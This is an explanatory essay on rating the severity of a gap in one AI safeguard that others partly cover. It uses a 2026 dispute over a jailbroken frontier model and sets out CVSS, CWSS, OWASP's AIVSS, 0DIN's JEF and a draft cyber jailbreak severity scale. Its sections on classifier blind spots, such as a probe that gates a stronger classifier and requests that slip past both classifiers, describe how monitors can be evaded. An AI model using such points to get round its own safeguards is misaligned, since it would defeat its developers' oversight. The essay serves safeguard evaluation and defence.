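# How severe is a gap in one AI safeguard when other safeguards partly cover it?

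## Layered AI safeguards and what it means to rate one gap

AI safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use of an AI model. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, use several at once. They restrict who may use the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, run automatic filters and search past conversations for misuse. Engineers call this defence in depth. Every layer misses some harmful use, and the companies rely on the other layers to catch much of it.

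This makes it hard to say how serious a newly found weakness is. Suppose a researcher shows that one filter fails on a certain kind of request, but a second filter stops most of those requests. The weakness might deserve a low rating because of the second filter, or the rating it would get if the second filter did not exist. Software security, bug-bounty programmes (which pay outsiders to report flaws) and reliability engineering have conflicting practices for such cases. In June 2026 a disagreement over the severity of one finding kept a widely used model offline for more than two weeks.

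### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

Access control determines who can use a model before anyone types a request, based on who the user is. It takes no account of what the user then asks. A great deal can depend on it. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with a full set of safeguards, while Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

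The user's request first goes to an input classifier, which checks its text before the main model replies. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that sorts text, in this case into requests the main model may answer and requests it may not. A blocked request may still get an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions.

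Requests that pass the input classifier reach the model, which has its own safeguard, refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so this safeguard acts while the model writes its reply, when the whole conversation is available to it. People have been getting around refusal training since the first chatbots. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that early systems were trivial to jailbreak. It attributes the later improvement partly to classifiers, because a harmful request then had to get past several systems instead of one.

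An output classifier checks the model's reply and can block it before it reaches the user. It can catch cases that an input classifier misses, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a plainly dangerous answer.

Real systems don't cleanly separate the two kinds of classifier. In the design that Anthropic describes for its newer classifiers, a lightweight probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. If an exchange looks suspicious, the probe sends it to a more powerful classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. This arrangement adds only about 1% to the compute required. But the powerful classifier never receives exchanges that the probe doesn't flag, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses. Counting the classifiers in a system can therefore overstate how many chances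 it has to stop a request.

Offline monitoring begins after the user has received the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in use at Anthropic. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and the model briefly assesses whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, and how urgently a human should review the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both detection rates are measured against that classifier, so they don't account for harm that both systems miss. Monitoring can also analyze many conversations together, which is one reason Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic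 on models of this class.

The last safeguard is account closure, which the developer can use if reviewers confirm misuse. It prevents further requests but can't take back answers the model has already given. Closure therefore comes too late if the user needed only a single dangerous piece of information, but it may be enough to stop an attack that needs the model's help over days. Zhang and colleagues mention an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers had used its coding tool to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations.

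Other developers use much the same safeguards under other names. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds another category, capability limits, which keep a model from having a dangerous ability.

### Gap, coverage and severity

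A gap is a class of harmful requests that one safeguard fails to stop. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a technique that gets harmful requests past one or more safeguards. An input classifier can have a gap even when nobody has a bypass that gets past every safeguard, because later safeguards stop every request the classifier misses.

When requests use a gap in one safeguard, coverage is the share of them that another safeguard stops. Coverage is usually partial, meaning that the other safeguard stops some of these requests but not all. It is specific to each gap, because a classifier that stops 95% of all harmful requests may stop a much smaller share of those that a different classifier has already missed. The share it fails to stop among those requests is its conditional miss rate, and coverage depends on this rate rather than the overall one. Offline monitoring does not fit this definition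 well, because it limits how long an attacker can keep using a gap but does not stop the first request.

Severity is how bad a gap is on a fixed scale, such as low to critical. It is easily confused with likelihood, risk and priority. Likelihood is the chance that someone will use the gap, and risk combines likelihood with severity. Priority is how soon the developer should fix the gap, which depends on risk and on practical matters such as how long the repair takes and what it would break. A technique that gives expert help with attacks on power grids, but is known only to the researcher who reported it, has high severity and, for now, low likelihood. A developer may fix a trivial gap the same afternoon because the fix is easy.

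Published scales do not always separate severity from likelihood. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, for instance, includes how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, which is closer to likelihood.

The distinction matters for partial coverage because assessors could account for a second safeguard at any of these points. One developer might lower the severity rating of a covered gap, while another might keep the rating and only give the repair a lower priority. Their engineers would do the same work in the same week, but a government official or customer who saw only the severity ratings would get a different impression from each.

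### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It warned that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could cause serious damage, but judged its new safeguards robust enough for general release. In over 1,000 hours of testing, an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unblocks most or all of a class of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards one in a brief first look. The institute's Xander Davies, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), said his team had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After two more days of work, it sometimes allowed several steps of malicious action with software tools.

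On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was reacting to a report from researchers at Amazon who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to CNAS, officials heard within days of the release that people at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". It did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal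 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so its full reasoning is not public. The worry was plausible, because only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. A large enough gap in them would have given those abilities to anyone with an account.

Anthropic considered the gap much less serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, called the finding a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people,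 and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The dispute is partly about severity and partly about the proper response, since someone could accept Anthropic's low rating and still think a short suspension was prudent while the facts were being established.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller account. It added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had meanwhile tried the same tasks on other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

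The company also trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

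Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the centre was judging the safeguards as a whole, not rating Amazon's finding. CNAS still described the severity as contested on June 26, and four days later Anthropic conceded in a post that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

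### Three reasons for calling a gap minor

People who call a gap minor can mean that its output is nearly harmless, that an attacker could get the same output elsewhere, or that another safeguard would stop the request. Anthropic made all three arguments in June, often within a few sentences of one another.

The argument from harmless output depends on what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that its classifiers deliberately block so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this band much wider than in any earlier launch, accepting many more false alarms to reduce misses. After the model's return, the company published the categories behind its cybersecurity classifiers. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes work such as exploit development,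 which professionals also do in authorised tests. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes debugging and managing software patches. The safety margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get beyond the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but only into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguous territory just past it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates its severity as low to moderate because the narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic rated all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor.

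The developer sets the margin and can move it. Anthropic later changed its biology classifier so that it triggered on far fewer benign requests than at launch. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, announced that even general users could have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to the work at issue in June. This fits the company's claim that Amazon's researchers had obtained little that was dangerous. Such changes also mean that the same output can count as a jailbreak under one policy and be allowed under the next, so the fact that a classifier should have blocked something is weak evidence of harm.

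The tests on weaker models supported a different argument, that the attacker could get the output elsewhere. This can hold even for output that is quite harmful, because the claim is only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what the attacker already has. It is easy to confuse with the argument that the output is harmless, and Anthropic's categories make it easier, because they treat finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models can also find it and as high-risk if they cannot.

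The remaining claim is that another safeguard would stop the request. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a separate case from launch week, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 through prompting. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak and pointed to the strength of the classifier system. In the Amazon dispute, the company relied less on this argument. In its June 12 statement, it described monitoring as a way to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly, and in its June 30 post, it promised "additional mitigation" from further layers if a jailbreak succeeded.

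An appeal to another safeguard, unlike the other two arguments, can hold even if the output is dangerous and unavailable elsewhere. It depends on that safeguard keeping the output from the attacker or stopping the attacker from carrying on for long. Checking this requires testing the remaining safeguards on the requests that got past the first one, since inspecting the output or trying the request on a rival's model would not show whether they work. The 99% figure from June does not come from such a test, because it describes a classifier that Anthropic trained on the reported behaviour after Amazon's researchers got through, not the safeguards in place at the time. A rating that relies on another safeguard can also become outdated even if the gap doesn't change, because the developer may retrain, loosen or remove that safeguard for unrelated reasons.

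### An invented example

The following example uses an invented system with an input classifier, an output classifier and an offline monitor. Its numbers are round to make different rating methods easy to compare. Any request that passes both classifiers gets a full answer. The requests ask for something seriously harmful that the attacker could not get elsewhere, so only the other safeguards could justify a low severity rating.

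The developer collects 1,000 harmful requests and runs each classifier on all of them separately, so that a block by one cannot hide a miss by the other. The input classifier misses 50. These are all of the test's requests from one family of similar requests, and this family is the reported gap. The output classifier also misses 50 of the 1,000, including 20 from the same family. The monitor reviews every conversation within a day, after the user has the answer, and the developer has not measured how often it would flag this family.

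How severe is the gap in the input classifier?

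## Rating the gap by itself: CVSS and scores modelled on it

One answer is to rate the gap alone, without counting the safeguards that partly cover it. Software security has come closest to this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw in software or hardware a severity score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, maintains the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023. The Base score, which is the number most people see, describes the flaw and leaves out most details of the installation around it.

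### The case for ignoring the other defences

A vendor usually can't know what protections its customers have placed around a product. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* compares equipment in a high-security government facility with the same equipment providing public Wi-Fi at a music festival. The vendor therefore publishes one score for a reasonable worst case, and each customer adjusts it for their own setup. If vendors guessed at their customers' firewalls instead, two scores could differ because of the guesses, and nobody could use them to compare the flaws.

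Defences also change. If a developer loosens a classifier that twenty low ratings relied on, all twenty become too low, and someone has to remember which ones they were.

Rating each gap alone also avoids the risk that two teams will each use the other's safeguard to excuse their own gap. In the invented example, each classifier stops 30 of the 50 requests that the other misses. Each team could cite the other classifier's 60% coverage and call its own gap minor, and then neither team would treat the 20 requests that get past both classifiers as urgent.

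The argument from differing customers is weaker for AI, because a developer that hosts its own model runs both classifiers and can test them together. The argument still partly applies, since developers sometimes offer one model with different safeguards to different users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### How CVSS arrives at a number

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, divides the metrics into four groups. The Base group has eleven. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit:

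- Attack Vector: whether the attacker can work over a network or needs to be closer, down to physical contact.
- Attack Complexity: whether the attacker has to get around security measures.
- Attack Requirements: whether the attack depends on conditions that nobody set up for security, such as winning a race between two processes.
- Privileges Required: what access the attacker needs beforehand.
- User Interaction: whether a victim has to do something.

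The other six describe loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, three for the vulnerable system and three for other systems affected through it. Each takes the value High, Low or None.

The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity, which covers whether attackers are using the flaw or have working code for it. The Environmental group lets the owner of an installation rate how much the affected system matters and replace any Base value with one that fits local conditions. Supplemental metrics add information but never change the score. If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental metrics, the score is calculated for the worst case. FIRST asks people to label scores by the metrics used, from CVSS-B for Base metrics alone to CVSS-BTE for Base, Threat and Environmental together.

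A score of 0.0 is rated None, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

CVSS 3.1 gave each metric value a numerical weight, combined the weights into impact and exploitability subscores, and computed the score from those, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. Version 4.0 relies on expert rankings instead. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how its working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared the sets in pairs, and the Elo algorithm, which is used to rank chess players, turned the comparisons into a ranking. Five of the group's more than thirty members then marked where they thought the boundaries between ratings such as Low and Medium should fall, and FIRST averaged their answers.

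To score a flaw, the calculator finds the set it belongs to and looks up the score of the worst combination in that set. It then subtracts a small amount based on how much less severe the flaw is than that combination.

A CVSS score is therefore a position in a ranking. A gap scored 8 is not twice as harmful as one scored 4, so multiplying a score by the share of requests that another safeguard misses would produce a number without a clear meaning.

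### Where other defences enter the score

Even the Base score takes some defences into account. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows about default protections such as built-in firewalls and rate limits. If the attack works only after the attacker gets around a protection built into the vulnerable system, Attack Complexity is High. The user guide describes a flaw in two versions of an operating system, where only the newer version has the relevant protection. The flaw can have a Base score for each version, but a vendor that publishes only one score must publish the higher.

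Redundancy can also affect the score. If an attack disables one component but the surrounding systems, by design, keep working normally, FIRST tells analysts not to record any damage to those systems.

Protections that a particular owner has added, which security professionals call compensating controls, belong in the Environmental metrics. The consumer guide describes a flaw with a Base score of 9.3 that gives a remote attacker complete control of a device. If the device is behind a firewall, the owner may change the Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, which lowers the score to 8.7.

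The nearest equivalent to a second classifier is an intrusion prevention system, which inspects network traffic and blocks known attacks. If it has a validated signature for the flaw, the owner may change Attack Complexity from Low to High. FIRST shows the score falling from 9.3 to 7.7, but that calculation also includes the firewall adjustment from the previous example. Without the firewall, the intrusion prevention system lowers the score only to 9.2.

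The owner decides how much credit a control deserves, because CVSS has no list of which controls justify which changes. FIRST recommends validating controls first and suggests that management might approve the changes. When the consumer guide combines network restrictions, limits on privileges, document screening and measures that reduce the damage, the score for the same 9.3 flaw drops to 1.0, or to 0.1 if there is also no known exploit.

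CVSS normally scores flaws one at a time, but FIRST has guidance for scoring attacks that combine several, which it calls vulnerability chaining. In its example, one flaw gives complete control of a machine but requires a local account. The other lets a remote attacker run code, with limited effect, if a user cooperates. Under CVSS 4.0, the two flaws score 8.5 and 5.3. The chain combines the easier access of the second flaw with the greater damage of the first, and scores 8.7. Analysts should publish the individual scores alongside the chain's.

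Under this guidance, an assessor can describe partial coverage in two ways. One is to treat the output classifier as a defence that stops 30 of the 50 requests in the reported gap. The other is to treat the classifier's failure on the remaining 20 as a second flaw and score the two flaws as a chain. Both descriptions fit the same test results, but only the first supports a lower score.

### The invented gap under CVSS

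If anyone can open an account on the invented system, most of the exploitability metrics are easy to fill in. The attacker works over a network, needs no special conditions and doesn't depend on a victim's mistake. FIRST doesn't count accounts that attackers can create for themselves, so Privileges Required is None. Nearly every jailbreak of a public chatbot would get the same values, so these metrics do little to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

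The impact metrics fit much worse. A model can explain how to do something dangerous without revealing anyone's secrets, altering any data or interrupting any service. A strict assessor would therefore enter None for all six metrics, giving a score of 0.0. That can't be right, because the example assumes that the gap gives attackers something seriously harmful. A more flexible assessor could treat the answer as restricted information that the system disclosed and set Confidentiality to High, which would give a score of 8.7.

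The output classifier belongs under Attack Complexity as a built-in protection, because FIRST's definitions treat a component that serves only one system as part of that system. Attack Complexity has only two values. High means that the attack depends on getting around a protection, and Low means that the attacker can expect repeatable success without doing so. The attacker would need another trick for 30 of the 50 requests but not for the other 20. FIRST tells analysts to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the flaw, who would send one of those 20, which argues for Low.

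An assessor who chose High anyway would get 8.2. Entering the classifier as an Environmental control gives the same score, because the calculation replaces the Base value with the modified one. The offline monitor doesn't change the score, because Attack Complexity excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes, and no scored metric measures the chance of catching the attacker afterwards.

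| Treatment of the gap | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading: no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | 0.0 | None |
| Answer counts as disclosed information | 8.7 | High |
| Same, with credit for the output classifier | 8.2 | High |
| Answer counts as disclosed information; no credit for the classifier; no known exploit or attack | 6.6 | Medium |
| Answer counts as disclosed information; no credit for the classifier; people could be injured | 9.7 | Critical |

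The output classifier changes the score by at most half a point, which leaves it in the same severity band. Secrecy changes the score by about two points. The choice between the two readings of impact changes it by almost the whole scale.

The last row uses Safety, an Environmental value for flaws that could predictably injure someone. FIRST intends it for flaws that affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, such as a medical device that stops working, so applying it here stretches its intended use. When a model helps with a weapon or an attack on infrastructure, the most important harm falls on people who have no connection to the model. The Base score doesn't include Safety, and its metrics don't measure harm to those people.

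Two further CVSS assumptions do not hold here. The vendor is meant to supply the Base score and the customer the Environmental score, but the developer of a hosted model supplies both and has an interest in the result. Base metrics are also meant to describe qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time, but a developer can retrain a classifier on a new family of requests within days, as Anthropic did in June.

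### CWSS and its explicit credit for controls

MITRE's *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2014) goes much further in crediting other defences. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has since marked this version, 1.0, obsolete. CWSS scores software weaknesses from 0 to 100, including ones that nobody has yet shown to be exploitable, by multiplying three subscores: one for the weakness itself, one for how easily attackers can reach it, and one for the environment.

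A factor called Internal Control Effectiveness covers protections built into the software, and External Control Effectiveness covers those outside it. In simplified form, the two subscores that contain them are:

Weakness = 4 × (10 × technical impact + 5 × privilege gained + 5 × layer of privilege gained + 5 × confidence in the finding) × internal control

Environment = (10 × business impact + 3 × likelihood of discovery + 4 × likelihood of exploit + 3 × prevalence) × external control ÷ 20

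The control factors multiply everything else in their subscores, so a control with a weight of 0.5 cuts the final score in half.

| Effectiveness | Meaning | Internal weight | External weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No control exists | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Limited | Might stop a casual attacker | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | Common, with limits a knowledgeable attacker can get around | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Indirect (defence in depth) | Not aimed at this weakness, but reduces the damage or makes an exploit harder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
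| Best available | Follows best practice, but a skilled and determined attacker may beat it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Complete | Fully effective | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Unknown | Too little information | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A complete internal control brings the score to zero because effectively no weakness remains. MITRE gives a complete external control a fixed weight of 0.1 rather than zero, because someone might accidentally remove it later.

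The weight for Unknown is harder to defend, because it gives an untested control more credit than one that tests have shown to be moderately effective. If a developer tested its output classifier and found it moderately effective, the factor applied to the gap's severity would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. MITRE acknowledges that Unknown values tend to produce low scores and suggests this might be useful because scores rise as information comes in, but for safeguards it gives developers a reason not to test.

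CWSS handles multiple controls more carefully. It separates controls inside the software from those outside it. Within each category, the assessor finds the strongest control on each route to the weakness, then scores the route where that control is weakest, because an attacker would choose it. Adding another classifier of equal strength to the same route doesn't change the score. This rule keeps an assessor from multiplying several weak controls to make the protection look strong, but it doesn't apply across the two categories. Two moderate controls inside the software count as 0.7, while one inside and one outside count as 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, even if they would fail on exactly the same requests.

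Suppose every other factor for the invented gap is at its maximum, so the score would be 100 without the output classifier. If the assessor rates the classifier as a moderate internal control, the score is 70. CWSS also allows custom weights for internal controls. The classifier misses 20 of the 50 requests in the gap, and using this conditional miss rate of 40% as the weight gives a score of 40. Mistakenly using the classifier's overall miss rate of 5% (50 of 1,000) would give a score of 5.

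These results look more precise than they are. MITRE warns that the CWSS formula still needs refinement and that multiplying so many factors pushes scores down. In 2014 the main users of CWSS were software security consultants and companies that sell code-analysis tools. However, CWSS has a number that changes with the amount of coverage, whereas under CVSS the same gap can only move between Low and High on one metric.

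### Criticisms of CVSS

The case for Base scores depends on different people giving the same flaw the same score, and often they don't. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who disagreed on particular metrics even for very common types of flaw. When 59 users later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most participants knew about CVSS's problems and still considered it useful.

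The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue of software flaws, compares other organisations' scores with its own. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026* (2026) covers 40 flaws scored by Wordfence, a security company. Each flaw has eight metrics, and 264 of the 320 values (82.5%) matched NVD's. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 05/01/2025* (2025) shows 246 matches out of 320 (76.9%) for another company. If the mismatches are spread across many flaws, the share of flaws with matching scores must be lower than these percentages, because one different value is enough to change a flaw's score.

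Some of the disagreements are about how much damage to assume. For a flaw in the first comparison, Wordfence recorded a High loss of confidentiality and no other damage, while the NVD recorded High for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the version 3.1 formula, Wordfence's ratings give a Medium score of 4.9 and the NVD's give a High score of 7.2. That 2.3-point difference is several times larger than the half point that the output classifier could account for in the invented example. For a flaw in the second comparison, the NVD said it chose the higher value because the description listed no limiting factors for confidentiality.

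These comparisons and the survey concern version 3.1. Version 4.0 tries to remove some of the ambiguity. For instance, the old Attack Complexity metric gave the same penalty for defeating a security measure as for winning a race condition by trying repeatedly, and FIRST has split it into Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. More precise definitions won't help much with AI safeguards until assessors agree on what counts as impact.

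Base scores have also been criticised as a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci found that choosing which flaws to fix by high CVSS score was no better than choosing at random. The existence of exploit code was a much better guide. FIRST's consumer guide reports that less than 6% of known flaws have a functioning exploit, yet Base scores are calculated as if one were available.

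FIRST replies that the Base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. To assess likelihood, it offers the Threat metrics and a separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. I think this reply fairly defends the definition.

In practice, most people see only the Base score. NVD publishes Base assessments and leaves its readers to assess the Threat and Environmental metrics. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the database, told README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* that organisations tend to rely on Base metrics alone and that this is "simply incorrect". If developers published Base-style scores for jailbreaks, officials and journalists would probably also read them as a measure of present danger.

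Some critics would stop using a single score. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees that lead to an action instead of a score. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its own version in 2022. Its analysts ask whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control the flaw gives them, and how far it threatens essential services and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from tracking the flaw to acting on it as soon as possible.

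SSVC can still take other defences into account. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, part of the SSVC documentation, lists the CVSS metric as an optional question for a decision tree. The tree for organisations that run vulnerable software also includes the system's exposure, and existing mitigations can lower the assessed exposure if they reliably interrupt an attack. Detection counts only if it is fast enough for someone to respond. By that standard, the invented system's monitor might count, but only against attacks that take days. Because SSVC sets priorities, the developer could take the monitor into account there without changing the gap's severity rating.

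### Adaptations for AI

FIRST allows other groups to add metrics to CVSS, provided they leave the existing ones unchanged. An extension for AI could include a metric for how much other safeguards cover the gap.

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the security non-profit OWASP, builds on CVSS but addresses a different problem. It is mainly for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions with little supervision. Version 0.5, from 2025, rates an agent on ten characteristics, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its memory, and adds the ratings into a score out of 10. It then uses this formula:

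AIVSS = (CVSS Base score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier reflects whether exploits exist. This version has no term for mitigations, so a second safeguard can affect the result only through the CVSS score. The formula halves that effect, so the output classifier's half point in the invented example becomes a quarter of a point. Averaging also lowers the rating of dangerous gaps in simple chatbots. If the invented system had an agent score of 2, the gap's rating would fall from 8.7 to about 5.4, although the harmful answer would be the same.

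The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), from Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, uses none of the CVSS metrics. It scores a jailbreak by how many vendors' models it works on, how many harmful subjects it works for, and how fully the output answers the request. These qualities distinguish jailbreaks far better than Attack Vector or User Interaction do. JEF has no separate term for overlapping safeguards either, but they can still change its score, because a request that an output classifier blocks produces no output to grade. The score therefore depends on whether the tester sends requests to the complete product, which includes the output classifier, or to the model alone.

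## Rating what a bypass gives an attacker

The impact metrics in CVSS describe damage to computer systems, but the worst harm from a jailbreak comes from what the attacker does with the model's answer. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which rates a jailbreak mainly by what it lets attackers do that they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic drafted it with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its strongest cybersecurity models for defensive work. The partners include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak a few weeks earlier.

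CJS has five levels. CJS-0 is for informational findings, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 correspond to Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, so a technique that makes a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) doesn't count.

### The four axes

Capability gain is how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploit code and weaker AI models. The axis runs from 0 to 4. A 4 means the output is as good as a domain expert's, or speeds up experts' own work considerably, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower because attackers need expertise of their own to sort through it, for example to pick out the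 three real vulnerabilities in a list of thirty.

Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Broad techniques do more damage because attackers can reuse them at scale. They are also more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into an attack. This means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other. In the outline Anthropic published on June 30, a jailbreak scores low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works with a single prompt or by the second try.

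Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. The score is 0 if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, mentions an intermediate case, a technique that ordinary red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) would find.

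### Adding up the scores

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 for a total of zero to CJS-4 for the highest totals. Mitchell classes a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. A technique that produces only a benign example of SQL injection (a well-known attack on databases), like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

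Adding scores suits a scale whose levels grow exponentially, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. A technique that is twice as broad and twice as easy to use should therefore count as roughly four times as serious. But if a technique gives attackers nothing, multiplication would rate it zero however broad it is, while addition might not. For example, a famous one-line trick that works on every subject but yields only textbook material would still collect points on three axes. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule that stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0 if capability gain is zero.

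The rule applies only when the gain is zero. A technique with a gain of 1 keeps all its points for being broad, easy and public, and may get most of its total from them. The choice between 0 and 1 on this axis can therefore matter more than any other one-point difference. It would probably have decided the rating of Amazon's finding in June. Anthropic's tests on weaker models support a gain of zero, while CNAS says the reports that reached US officials were of information useful for cyberattacks.

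### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a very large number of Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers take over servers remotely. Anthropic uses Log4Shell in three related examples of how the scale works.

In two of the three examples, a hypothetical attacker jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and has it find Log4Shell, which no other tool or model can find at the time. Attackers would gain a great deal, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so attackers gain nothing and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three cases, but the rating changes because attackers' other tools have improved.

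If the 2021 jailbreak could find only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, and its total might look modest for a vulnerability that endangered servers around the world. Anthropic allows assessors to raise the computed level for several reasons, including when an output would need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

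A CJS level therefore applies only at a particular date, and it also depends on how well rival companies protect their models. In tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, but the testers did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

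Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives attackers only what they could get from a jailbroken Gemini for $300. The capability gain is close to zero if measured against other jailbroken models, but it may be large if measured against what other models do when asked normally. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean either baseline.

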